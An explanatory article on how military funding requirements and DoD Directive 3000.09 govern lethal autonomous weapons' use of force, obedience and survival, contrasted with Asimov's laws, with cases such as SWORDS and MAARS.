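# Military funding for lethal autonomous robots: what it requires on use of force, obedience and self-preservation

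## The claim that armies pay for the opposite of Asimov's laws

A lethal autonomous robot is a machine that can find a target and attack it with deadly force without a person directing each step. Armed forces already own machines that do part of this, such as homing missiles and ship guns that fire by themselves, and they pay for research into machines that would do more. This funding comes with requirements, which can cover what a robot must be able to do, who may command it and whether it has to come back. Engineers then build the robot to meet them.

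Public argument about how robots ought to behave tends to start somewhere else, in fiction. In his 1942 story "Runaround", the American writer Isaac Asimov set out three laws for the robots in his stories:

1. A robot may not injure a human being, and may not stand by while one comes to harm.
2. A robot must obey the orders that humans give it, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless doing so conflicts with the First or Second Law.

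The laws always put human safety before obedience, and obedience before the robot's own survival. Asimov later added a "Zeroth Law" above all three that forbids harm to humanity as a whole.

Asimov wrote his laws for fiction, not as engineering advice. Peter W. Singer calls them "a plot device" in *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong* (2009), an opinion piece for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The stories are about robots that follow the laws and still go astray. In one, the robots recognise only a certain group of people as human, and commit genocide without breaking any law. John Arquilla, a professor of defence analysis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, takes the laws more seriously in Communications of the ACM, as an attempt to steer artificial intelligence towards peaceful uses. If so, they had little effect. Arquilla notes that within months of the story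 that introduced them, the US Army Air Corps was bombing with the Norden bombsight, a computer joined to an autopilot. Pilots routinely gave it control of the aircraft for the final run to the target, and the bombs missed by a quarter of a mile on average.

### Sawyer's suggestion and Singer's argument

The idea that military funding leads robots away from Asimov's laws was in print before Singer took it up. *Robot Ethics*, a 2007 editorial in *Science* by the Canadian science-fiction writer Robert J. Sawyer, opens with an uncrewed American aircraft whose operators had, two months earlier, bombed two people who appeared to be planting explosives near Qayyarah in Iraq. Sawyer then notes that South Korea had a Robot Ethics Charter, a European research network was planning guidelines, and Japan had issued policies for robots in the home, while the United States had nothing comparable. He suggests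 that this "may be" because many American robots serve the military and exist to harm people. His suggestion is a guess about why the United States lacked a code of ethics, and it does not address obedience or self-preservation.

Singer argues more broadly that Asimov's laws do not govern real robots, and he gives three reasons. The first is that the laws are fiction, and the second is that nobody knows how to program them. Rodney Brooks of iRobot, which developed the PackBot military robot and the Roomba vacuum cleaner, told people who asked that he could not build the laws into his machines. The third reason, which Singer considers the most important, is what people use robots for, and he discusses it law by law.

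On force, Singer points out that nobody puts a Hellfire missile on a Reaper drone, or a machine gun on the ground robot MAARS (the Modular Advanced Armed Robotic System), to keep people from harm. On obedience, he asks whether he would want Osama bin Laden to be able to give his robot orders. As for survival, armies send robots on dangerous missions because nobody dies when a robot is lost, and a survival instinct would defeat that purpose. Singer concludes that much of the funding for robotics research comes from a military that "explicitly wants robots that can kill". These robots, he writes, "won't take orders from just any human" and are indifferent to their own survival.

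The word "explicitly" is poorly supported, because Singer cites no requirement, contract or budget line. He infers what the buyer wants from what the machines do. That inference is reasonable for the use of force, since a missile rail has few other uses. It is weaker for obedience and self-preservation, and all three parts of the claim need to be stated more precisely before anyone can check them.

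### Three questions for a document or a machine

"Robots that can kill" covers both remotely piloted weapons and machines that use force on their own. A Reaper's crew pilots it remotely and fires its missiles. Asimov's First Law is about what a robot does of its own accord, so a remotely piloted drone neither keeps nor breaks it. *Military 2.0*, an article on emerging weapons written for the *Journal of Military Ethics*, does not count MAARS as a robot because, by its manufacturer's account, the machine seems to have no autonomy. The useful questions are therefore when a machine may use force and who chooses the target.

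The bin Laden example has a different problem. A robot can reject strangers' orders and still obey its commanders, whereas the opposite of the Second Law would let it refuse its commanders too. Asimov's robots may refuse only orders to hurt somebody, and removing the First Law would remove that exception. Orders can also come from the wrong person. Arquilla recalls Iran's claim that it hacked an American drone in 2011 and landed it safely on Iranian soil. The relevant questions are whose orders the machine follows and when it may stop following them.

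Singer's contrast is weakest on self-preservation. Asimov ranked self-protection last, so one of his robots would walk up to a bomb if ordered to. The military robot differs only in that it does not protect itself by default. Even without a survival instinct, a machine may still have to survive because its owner wants to recover it or keep it out of enemy hands. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (US Department of Defense, 2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires any weapon with autonomous functions to be protected against tampering and cyber attack. Soldiers sometimes care what happens to these machines, and according to Arquilla, ground robots have received medals and ceremonial burials. The remaining question is how far the machine must protect itself, and for whose benefit.

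### How much research money is military

Singer puts no number on "much of the funding". For the same period, *Military 2.0* puts the US government's research and development budget at about $143 billion in fiscal year 2010. About 60% of that, or roughly $86 billion, went to national defence, not counting related work on space, energy and basic science. Health research received 20%.

The figure shows that the military was the largest single source of public research money in the United States when Singer wrote. But it is sixteen years old and doesn't measure robotics funding directly, since the total includes every other kind of defence research and leaves out companies' own spending. It also doesn't apply to other countries. The share there was probably lower, since the same article reports that the United States was then spending about seven times as much on its military as China, the next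 largest spender.

Military robots also need not be lethal. *Military 2.0* lists robots in use or under development for the US military, including the PackBot, which finds and defuses roadside bombs, a machine that lifts wounded soldiers out of danger, and an underwater vehicle that maps the seabed. None of these reverses the First Law, and the bomb-disposal robot arguably serves it. A large military share of research spending would therefore not establish Singer's claim, even if all that money went to robots. The evidence has to come from the funding terms for particular machines.

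### From funding to requirement

Those terms come in about six forms. A research grant mostly describes an aim. The other five bind somebody, though not always the company that builds the machine. To see how they differ, suppose that an armed ground vehicle loses its radio link to the operator. Engineers use "lost link" to mean both this failure and whatever behaviour they have programmed for it.

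A research grant might pay a laboratory to find out whether a vehicle could drive itself back to the last place where it had a signal. The laboratory owes the funder only some work and a report. If the vehicle fails, the project has still produced a finding, and no army has promised to buy anything. A grant therefore indicates what a funder wants to learn, but is poor evidence of what the funder will accept in the field. The American approval process reflects this difference. Senior officials review certain autonomous weapons before "formal development", which begins only after the early work of maturing the technology, and earlier research does not need their approval.

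A programme requirement expresses an aim as a number, such as the vehicle returning within ten minutes in 95 of 100 trials. The lowest acceptable value is called the threshold. Some requirements are so important that failing one can end the programme, and the Pentagon calls these key performance parameters. Department of Defense policy makes the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, responsible for assessing them, while the department's research chief oversees the writing of "concrete, testable requirements".

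A safety standard is not binding until a policy or contract cites it. Directive 3000.09 cites Military Standard 882E, the US military's standard for system safety. Engineers following that standard would have to address the hazard of a loaded gun on a vehicle returning to base unsupervised.

The armed services must also have lawyers check every planned purchase or modification of such a weapon against domestic and international law, above all the law of war. This review sets no performance figures, but it can stop a weapon altogether.

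All of this is subject to the policy directive, which binds the department's own offices and commanders and applies to companies only through the requirements and contracts those offices write. The directive restricts funding directly by allowing the services to consider for support only weapons that are technically feasible, lawful and consistent with its standards. It also requires a weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended to break off or get further input from its operator. In that situation, the imaginary vehicle would have to break off, because with its link down it could not reach its operator. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the directive's senior review in cases of urgent military need.

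A contract clause binds both buyer and seller, and either can use it to set limits. Such clauses decide whether a machine's maker has any say in whose orders it follows. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) describes a dispute in which the AI company Anthropic wanted a contractual assurance that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be free to use it in any way it deemed lawful. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June 2026, directs agencies to make sure, by contract clauses or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval. It also directs them to end contracts, as far as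 the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

The Pentagon is now shortening parts of this chain. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports on a memo of 28 September 2026 about weapons against drones. Lawyers should finish their review within ten days of receiving the information they need, and a service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Both reviews are still required, but there is less time for each. Two days later Hegseth set up Project Agincourt, which covers autonomous systems generally. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, its tasks include trying a new way of buying these systems that connects operators, developers and manufacturers and emphasizes rapid testing and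 fielding. That may change who writes the requirements and how early they write them.

### Autonomous, semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons

The most widely used terms for the first of the three questions, about force, come from the glossary of Directive 3000.09. The distinction they draw depends on target selection, meaning the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement.

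A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only the targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. A familiar example is a "fire and forget" missile, which steers itself to an enemy aircraft after a pilot selects the target and launches. A semi-autonomous weapon may track targets, rank those already selected and time the shot on its own, as long as a person chooses what to hit.

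Under the Pentagon's directive, an autonomous weapon system is one that, after somebody activates it, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, detects and destroys enemy radar transmitters without anyone choosing the particular radar after launch. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) considers the Harpy arguably autonomous under the American definition, which would make the category more than thirty years old. The 2012 version of the directive referred to a "human operator". The 2023 version drops "human", but the meaning is the same because, as Human Rights Watch (2023) points out, it defines an operator as a person.

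An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system also selects its own targets, but an operator can stop it before it does unacceptable damage. The Phalanx gun on warships is one when its crew switches it to full automatic and stands ready to shut it off. It finds, tracks and shoots down incoming missiles, many of which move too fast for human reflexes.

The borders are less firm in practice than in the definitions. A "particular formation of enemy tanks" counts as a specific target group, while a model of tank does not. Just Security gives a hypothetical case in which a drone swarm is sent after a formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt them down one by one, it is unclear whether the operator or the machines selected those targets.

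A weapon's category can also change while its hardware stays the same. The American company Anduril sells a drone called Altius that can recognise and track targets and carry out a whole mission by itself, and has marketed it with an operator in a supervising role. But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final decision on each attack, so a drone capable of autonomous use reportedly serves as a semi-autonomous weapon. Inspecting an Altius would not fully reveal when it may use force, because that depends partly on the orders of the unit that flies it. The definitions may also change, since the June 2026 memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive.

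## The US directive on autonomy in weapon systems

Directive 3000.09 is the US military's main policy on weapons that choose their own targets. The Department of Defense issued it in November 2012. It was the first policy any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013). The department updated some titles and references in 2017 and replaced the whole text in January 2023. Both versions cover armed machines and guided munitions that can select targets automatically, whether or not the force is lethal. They exclude cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles and mines, although mines also go off without an operator choosing the victim.

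The 2012 text of the directive let the armed services develop autonomous weapons from the start, though some kinds needed approval from senior officials. The directive is mostly a list of things a weapon must be able to do, with a procedure for deciding who checks that it can do them. Some readers have mistakenly taken it for a ban. *US killer robot policy*, an article from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), mentions one account in which the policy promises that a human will always decide when a robot kills a person, and others in which it imposes a ten-year moratorium. The mistaken idea of a moratorium may have come from the 2012 text's expiry date, which was ten years off.

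### What the weapon must be able to do

The directive's basic rule on force is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". It never defines "appropriate". A commander can exercise this judgment in advance, when deciding where to send the weapon, against what and for how long. The rule can't require a person to approve each shot, because the same directive provides for weapons that engage targets without further human input. Paul Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, calls the phrase a centrepiece of the American position in United Nations talks. Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive and now works at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

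The limits on time and area are more concrete than the word "appropriate" because an engineer can test them with a clock and a map. Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy radars in one valley during the next hour. When the hour ends or the drone reaches the edge of the valley, it must break off or get new input from its operator. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field a weapon that is unbounded in time and geography. However, the directive sets no maximum, so a commander could also satisfy it with limits of a week and a whole province.

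The people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon, not the weapon itself, must judge whether an attack is lawful. The Department of Defense requires designers to minimise failures, but the directive's glossary says this "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". Asimov's First Law would have prohibited any weapon it governed from engaging human targets.

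The requirements on obedience concern the operator's controls and keeping everyone else from interfering. The interface must show which actions the operator has to perform and which the machine will perform, report the machine's status, and give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off. If the weapon uses AI, the Pentagon must be able to disengage or deactivate it when it behaves in unintended ways. Tests before fielding must show that technicians can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct such behaviour. Protection against tampering and hacking must match the harm an intruder could do, and the services must keep monitoring whether the weapon resists "interference by unauthorized parties".

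No clause lets the weapon refuse an order from its commander. The closest is the requirement that it break off an attack that would exceed its limits, but in doing so the weapon is following the commander's earlier instructions. The policy therefore fits Singer's phrase about robots that won't take orders from just any human, but it does not support the stronger idea of a robot that disobeys its own side.

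The directive covers the weapon's own survival in much less detail. The measures against tampering and hacking protect control of the machine but do little to prevent physical damage. One clause requires the services to test a weapon properly even if it lacks "a survivability Key Performance Parameter", so the drafters evidently expected some weapons to have no binding requirement to survive. This is fairly good evidence for Singer's claim that the military does not need its robots to care about their existence, though the directive only permits this indifference and does not require it. One of the exemptions from senior review also makes it easier to defend an uncrewed vehicle by force.

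### Two reviews, four exemptions and a waiver

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also approve fielding. Fielding means any operational use, including the use of a prototype sent to a war zone.

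At the development stage, the officials verify that the weapon's design allows for human judgment when used as commanders expect, that the weapon can stay within its limits, and that its targeting logic accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. They also require test plans and a preliminary legal review. At the fielding stage, they require completed tests, trained operators, a working method for spotting changes that could cause failures, and a final legal review.

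Four kinds of weapon can skip both reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against equipment such as missiles, when the attack is too fast or too large to handle otherwise
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels against equipment
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example some forms of electronic attack

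Exempt weapons still have to meet the design requirements and pass ordinary testing and legal review. Commanders need specific approval to modify an exempt weapon or use it for something outside its exemption.

The Deputy Secretary can waive the reviews in urgent cases, a power Scharre calls an escape clause from the entire approval process. The design requirements still apply after a waiver, since they are in a different part of the text, but the senior officials no longer have to verify that the weapon meets them.

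### Four invented weapons in the flow chart

The 2023 directive includes a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. The first step is to check whether an earlier approval already covers the weapon, or whether the service intends to use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon. The other exemptions are then checked in turn. If any of these applies, the weapon goes through the ordinary purchasing process. Otherwise, it goes to the senior officials.

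If an operator picks out a particular tank on a video feed and launches a munition at it, the munition is a semi-autonomous weapon. It may track the tank and steer itself into it, but a person has chosen the target. The first question in the chart is enough to establish that no senior review is needed.

Now the army wants the same munition to search an area and attack any tank of one model. A model of tank does not count as a specific target group, so the munition is selecting its own target, which makes it autonomous. It needs both reviews even though a tank is equipment, because it uses lethal force and is searching for targets rather than defending anything.

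The rule is less clear if the army buys one munition that can do both jobs. Scharre reads the 2023 wording as requiring review of any weapon with an autonomous mode. But the text refers to modes in which a weapon is "intended to function" autonomously, and the chart likewise refers to intended use. A service could argue that a hunting mode doesn't count if the manufacturer built it in but the service doesn't plan to use it. Scharre's reading seems closer to the purpose of the rule.

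The next weapon is a gun on an uncrewed boat. It detects approaching drones and shoots them down by itself while an operator on another ship watches and can stop it. The exemption for defending uncrewed vessels covers this gun. Scharre points out that, unlike the exemption for crewed ships, this one does not require the attack to be urgent or massive. The gun must still go through the ordinary approval process, which Hegseth's memo of September 2026 speeds up for weapons against drones. According to ExecutiveGov, officials are to issue interim or time-limited approvals when tests show low or manageable risk, and commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon.

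The gun qualifies because its design lets an operator intervene, but nobody can intervene when jamming cuts the link. The directive lists degraded communications as a cause of failure and requires designers to minimise the consequences, but it does not specify whether the gun should stop firing. The boat's designers and the officials who write its requirements must decide that.

Finally, suppose people climb onto the boat to steal it, and the navy wants the gun to select and shoot them. People are not materiel targets, so no exemption applies and the gun needs both reviews, even with an operator watching. The officials could approve it, since the directive does not ban targeting people. A commander at sea could not switch the gun from drones to boarders without that approval, although the navy could seek a waiver if the need were urgent.

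If an operator chose each boarder and the gun only aimed, that use would be semi-autonomous. But the gun would still have its autonomous mode for drones, and the directive is unclear about whether one weapon can rely on two exemptions at once. The 2023 text created the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group partly to advise the services on such questions.

### How the 2023 text differs from the 2012 text

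The core definitions and the two-stage review survived the rewrite. Several of the conditions around them changed.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that the weapon works as anticipated | To "provide sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant conditions |
| "Specific target group" | No definition | A particular formation counts, a type of tank does not |
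| Supervised defence of crewed bases and vehicles | Exempt if the weapon is at the base or on the vehicle | Exempt even if the weapon is elsewhere on a network |
| Supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles | Senior review | Exempt |
| Supervised weapons that target people | Outside the exemption, by name | Outside the exemption, which covers only equipment |
| Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms after lost link | May not select new targets | No specific rule |
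| Changes to an approved weapon | No specific rule on new senior review | New review if the differences are substantial |
| Request for a waiver | Three officials named jointly, with no waiver of the legal review | Any one of four officials, with no stated exception for the legal review |

Some of the changes tighten the rules and others loosen them. The limit on area is stricter, and Scharre considers the definition of "specific target group" the most significant clarification in the document, because the term had caused considerable confusion about how autonomous a weapon could be and still count as semi-autonomous. The wording on tests is looser, however, and the exemptions are wider. Under the 2012 rules, an exempt autonomous gun had people next to it who could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The boat gun is on a vessel with nobody aboard, and would have needed senior approval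 under those rules.

Legal reviews are still required when the senior review is waived. The 2023 text no longer states this explicitly, but a separate clause requires the services to carry out legal reviews, and the waiver covers only the senior-review section and the paragraph that requires the approvals.

In 2012 the Department of Defense required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that, if communications were degraded or lost, the weapon would not select and engage targets that "an authorized human operator" had not already chosen. This was the only part of the policy that addressed what an armed robot should do after losing contact with its operator. For example, if an operator had picked out a truck just before jamming cut the link, an armed drone could still attack that truck but could not look for another one.

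The 2023 text omits this sentence, but part of the rule still follows from the definitions. A drone designed to find a second truck by itself after losing its link has an autonomous mode, so it needs senior review. The 2012 directive would have had much the same result, since a weapon outside its lost-link rule could also go to the senior officials for approval. The omission therefore did not legalise something that had been forbidden outright.

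The change did remove a clear instruction to engineers. A programme office could copy the 2012 sentence into a specification and test compliance by jamming the radio. If a software fault now makes the drone attack a second truck, the only applicable rules are the general ones on staying within the commander's intentions and reducing failures to "acceptable levels". Scharre's clause-by-clause commentary does not mention the change, and the directive gives no reason for it. The drafters may have thought the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon made the sentence redundant, but it was not redundant for a drone with a faulty targeting program.

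The 2012 text let supervised weapons select targets "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". The 2023 text refers to materiel targets instead, which Scharre considers the same in substance. In both versions, the exclusion of people only determines which weapons can skip the senior review, and does not ban weapons that target people. It also protects people less than the wording suggests, because Scharre's examples of permitted targets include aircraft and vehicles, which often have people inside.

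### Canning's proposal to target weapons and not people

The distinction between people and equipment predates the directive. In 2006 John Canning, an engineer at the US Navy's surface warfare centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, proposed that armed autonomous machines should target weapons and leave the targeting of people to humans. A machine could then fire at a missile launcher on its own, but an attack aimed at the launcher's crew would need a human decision. The proposal is difficult to apply because weapons in use tend to have people in them or holding them.

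There is no good evidence that Canning's proposal influenced the directive, although the two are clearly similar. Neither version of the directive names Canning, and Scharre, who led the group that wrote the original, doesn't mention him when explaining the clause. The directive is also stricter than the proposal in requiring senior review for a munition that hunts tanks, even though it attacks only weapons, and looser in allowing a machine to target people if the officials agree. A simpler explanation for the resemblance is that the drafters wanted to exempt the defensive weapons the United States already had, such as the Phalanx gun and the Patriot missile system.

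### Human Rights Watch's criticism and the Pentagon's reply

In a review published three weeks after the new directive's release, Human Rights Watch objects mainly that the policy prohibits nothing. It wants bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on weapons that work without meaningful human control, a standard with no agreed definition. The directive permits both after senior review, and sometimes without one. It also binds only the Department of Defense, so it does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which also uses armed drones.

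Many of the narrower criticisms concern wording, and a Pentagon official answered several of them at a briefing for civil society groups on 30 January 2023. Human Rights Watch noticed that "shall" had become "will" in the central rule on human judgment. The official replied that the change was not intentional and followed the department's style guide, which does tell writers not to use "shall".

The dispute over the word "control" is more substantial. In 2012 the directive required weapons robust enough to minimise failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The 2023 version of that clause mentions only minimising failures. According to the official, the drafters cut the phrase for technical accuracy, because people kept asking how control differed from judgment. Human Rights Watch prefers "control" because it covers the physical act of stopping a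 weapon as well as the decision to do so. The change makes little difference to protection against intruders, since other clauses still require weapons to resist interference by unauthorised parties. The objection is stronger when it concerns the operator's ability to stop a weapon, although the directive partly addresses this by requiring controls that deactivate the weapon's functions.

Human Rights Watch also worries about the new definition of an "unintended engagement", the kind of accident the directive is meant to prevent. The old definition covered force "resulting in damage to" unintended targets, while the new one covers force "against" them, which might leave out damage to civilian buildings near a legitimate target. The official maintained that the drafters had meant to broaden the term. The definition goes on to include unacceptable collateral damage beyond what the law of war,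 the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow, which answers much of the criticism, but Human Rights Watch ends its quotation just before that part.

Its complaint about "appropriate levels of human judgment" is harder to answer, because neither version of the directive explains what level is appropriate or who decides. In practice, the senior officials decide for the weapons they review and the services decide for the rest, but outsiders cannot find out what standard they apply.

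There is also no known record of review decisions. A Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, and a Congressional Research Service paper updated in November 2022 still listed no known case of a weapon going through it. The paper's explanation was that the United States was not known to be developing lethal autonomous weapons. When Human Rights Watch and others asked at the briefing, the official would not comment on individual systems. According to Scharre, nothing in the purchasing process before 2023 required a programme to check whether its weapon needed the review, which may also help explain the lack of known cases. The new directive calls for a written record whenever a military service decides that an exemption applies. This should make it harder for a weapon to miss a review it needs, but the directive does not require the Pentagon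 to publish these records.

### Changes in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure by which American forces decide what to fire at. It did not publicly disclose the revision, but Bloomberg reported the contents in June, in an article NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". The chapter acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but the doctrine does not provide them.

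The doctrine describes where the military expects to go and does not approve any weapon. Directive 3000.09 already allowed completely autonomous systems, subject to review. The doctrine is still informative because it presents human monitoring as the likely future of targeting in general, whereas the directive exempts supervised autonomous weapons from review only when they are used for defence against equipment.

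A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. That may accurately describe present practice, but the directive has never required a human in the loop, and a statement to a reporter does not bind the department's programme offices.

The presidential memorandum NSPM-11, signed on 5 June, set the 90-day deadline for updating the directive and requires a review every year. The 2012 text lasted ten years with only administrative changes. With yearly reviews, the rules for a weapon could change several times between the start of its development and its fielding.

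The memorandum gives some idea of what the White House wants from the new text. Under the update, AI systems that the Pentagon adopts must "respect the chain of command". The memorandum defines that chain as a succession of individuals who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective", but does not address what a machine should do if the objective is unlawful. The systems must also be controllable, meaning that somebody can monitor them and take corrective action. An operator-supervised weapon could meet that requirement without anyone approving its targets.

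The memorandum does not contain the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" or require the Pentagon to drop it. The new directive could therefore keep the phrase, but the memorandum's stated priorities are obedience to commanders and faster adoption. Agencies must eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could easily include the two senior reviews. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, observes that the memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command and not with an outside regulator. The Council links the rule on terminating suppliers' contracts to the Pentagon's legal battle with Anthropic. The White House also ordered a classified annex on sensitive issues, so some of the new policy may never be public.

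The Pentagon's existing conditions on AI are not working especially well. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (KJZZ, 2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets automatically. Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that teaches staff about the tenets had filled three of its ten authorised positions.

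Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a formal instruction. The obligation is stronger for weapons under Directive 3000.09, because the directive itself requires them to follow the department's AI principles and to be monitored after fielding. The survey does not show how many of the ten projects were such weapons, and some were at an early stage. But if programme offices have trouble turning the tenets into requirements, they probably have the same trouble with the directive's AI clauses.

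The deadline for the new directive passed on 3 September 2026. No replacement had become public by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest published version. The Pentagon has moved ahead with plans for a new autonomous warfare command without waiting for the replacement. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that the leaders of Project Agincourt had issued guidance for setting up the command, two months after Hegseth proposed it.

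## Armed ground robots in the United States and South Korea

*Public Law 106-398*, the U.S. defence authorisation act for fiscal 2001, was passed twelve years before the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09. It set a goal that one-third of operational ground combat vehicles be uncrewed by 2015, and one-third of deep-strike aircraft by 2010. It also reserved $100 million of the budget of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, for programmes with the armed services to demonstrate such aircraft and vehicles.

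Later accounts sometimes describe the act as stricter than it was. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a report funded by the US Navy's research office, calls the goals mandates and says that a third of the vehicles "must be unmanned". The act calls this only "a goal" and sets no penalty for missing it.

The goal was to field "unmanned, remotely controlled technology", and the section has no rule on when a machine may fire. For the demonstration programmes, Congress accepted autonomous, semi-autonomous and remotely controlled vehicles, as long as the military could deploy, re-task, recover and redeploy them. A vehicle built for a one-way mission would not have qualified. This requirement counts somewhat against Singer's claim that the military wants robots with no concern for their own existence, although Congress did not specify how many vehicles had to return.

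The act's ground goal covered only vehicles bought through Future Combat Systems, the Army's plan for a new family of networked vehicles. Defense Secretary Robert Gates cancelled that programme in 2009, so no vehicles could count towards the goal. The Army would have missed it even if other vehicles had counted, because its tanks and armoured carriers still had crews in 2015.

### SWORDS in Iraq

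The first armed ground robots the Army sent to Iraq came from a much smaller project. SWORDS (the Special Weapons Observation Reconnaissance Detection System) was a Talon, a small tracked bomb-disposal robot, fitted with an M249 light machine gun. The Army's armament research centre developed it with Foster-Miller, the Massachusetts company that made the Talon.

To fire the robot's gun, an operator had to identify a target on its video feed and then press a button, which could be done from up to half a mile away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq*. The Army wanted assurance that nothing but the operator's command could set the gun off, and Magnuson reported in *First armed ground robot readied for deployment* that the robots were to have two years of safety testing for this purpose. Michael Zecca, who managed the programme for the Army, said in 2007 that,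 as a result, arming the gun took three steps, with both physical and electronic safeties, and that the operator had a kill switch.

Zecca also described a partial fix for the lost-link problem. Weak signals had sometimes delayed commands by as much as eight seconds, so the engineers made the robot ignore any command that did not arrive promptly. Without this change, if an operator pressed the button to fire at a gunman in a doorway and the signal stalled, the robot could fire eight seconds later, when somebody else might be standing there.

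Three robots went to Iraq with the 3rd Infantry Division in June 2007. *Rifle Robots Rigged and Ready* (2007) reports that the Army had approved 80 more under an urgent procedure, but that a spokesman blamed limited funding for the delay in supplying them. At the price Strange Horizons gives, $230,000 per robot, the 80 would cost about $18 million. This was a small amount for an army fighting two wars, so the shortage of money probably also reflected a low priority.

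The three robots hardly moved once they arrived in Iraq, where they sat behind sandbags. Foster-Miller's Robert Quinn told National Defense that senior Army leaders were uncomfortable with sending them on combat missions for safety reasons, and that the robots ended up in fixed positions. If a mobile weapon can't move, Quinn asked, "why not just put it on a tripod?" The robots also had little protection against anyone who got close. *Gun-toting robots*, a short item in the same magazine, suggests that a child with a baseball bat could easily defeat one.

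### Reports that the gun moved by itself

In April 2008 Kevin Fahey, the Army's executive officer for ground forces, told a robotics conference that "the gun started moving when it was not intended to move". The remark spread quickly and became exaggerated. The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) claimed that the robots had rebelled almost as soon as they reached Iraq, and that the Army had retired them from combat until it could upgrade them.

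Foster-Miller called this an urban legend. Its spokeswoman, Cynthia Black, acknowledged three uncommanded movements, all before the robot's safety certification. In Gizmodo's *Combat Robots Not Being Withdrawn From Iraq Says Company, Human Masters Safe*, she attributes them to a loose wire, a broken solder joint, and a burnt-out motor that let a robot slide backwards down a hill. The company had fixed the two electrical faults with double soldering and redundant circuits. Fahey himself confirmed in an email that SWORDS was still deployed.

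Black worked for the manufacturer and had an interest in playing the problem down, but the correction seems right on the main point. The Register reported that Fahey had described the robot apparently trying to aim its gun at friendly soldiers, but its quotation from him mentions only unintended movement. Fahey's original remark also had some basis. A year later, in AFCEA's *Armed Ground Robots Prepare for Action*, Lieutenant Colonel Matt England, who wrote Army requirements for ground robots, still listed uncontrolled weapon movements among SWORDS's limitations. England had opposed the deployment because he doubted the robot's mechanical reliability and the soldiers' training.

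Requiring a person to fire the gun does not fully solve this problem, because the button controls only the trigger and a separate motor turns the gun. A broken joint could swing a loaded gun towards friendly troops, making the robot more dangerous without violating the firing rule.

The reason the project ended is less clear. In *Pandora's Box*, a paper for the US Naval War College, Shay (2010) writes that the Army stopped the test before the robots had fired a shot and never explained why. But in the statement Shay quotes, the Army describes robots still in Iraq, where soldiers had used them for surveillance and guard duty, and mentions unresolved technical issues and a lack of current funding. Safety concerns and money probably both contributed.

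### MAARS and Future Combat Systems

MAARS, the successor to SWORDS, carried a heavier M240B machine gun and four grenade launchers. QinetiQ, Foster-Miller's owner, delivered the first one in 2008 with funding from the Pentagon's programme for bomb disposal and low-intensity conflict. An operator still controlled the weapons remotely. Shay repeats the manufacturer's sales claim that MAARS was more mobile, more lethal, safer and easier to control than SWORDS, but this claim is not a testable requirement.

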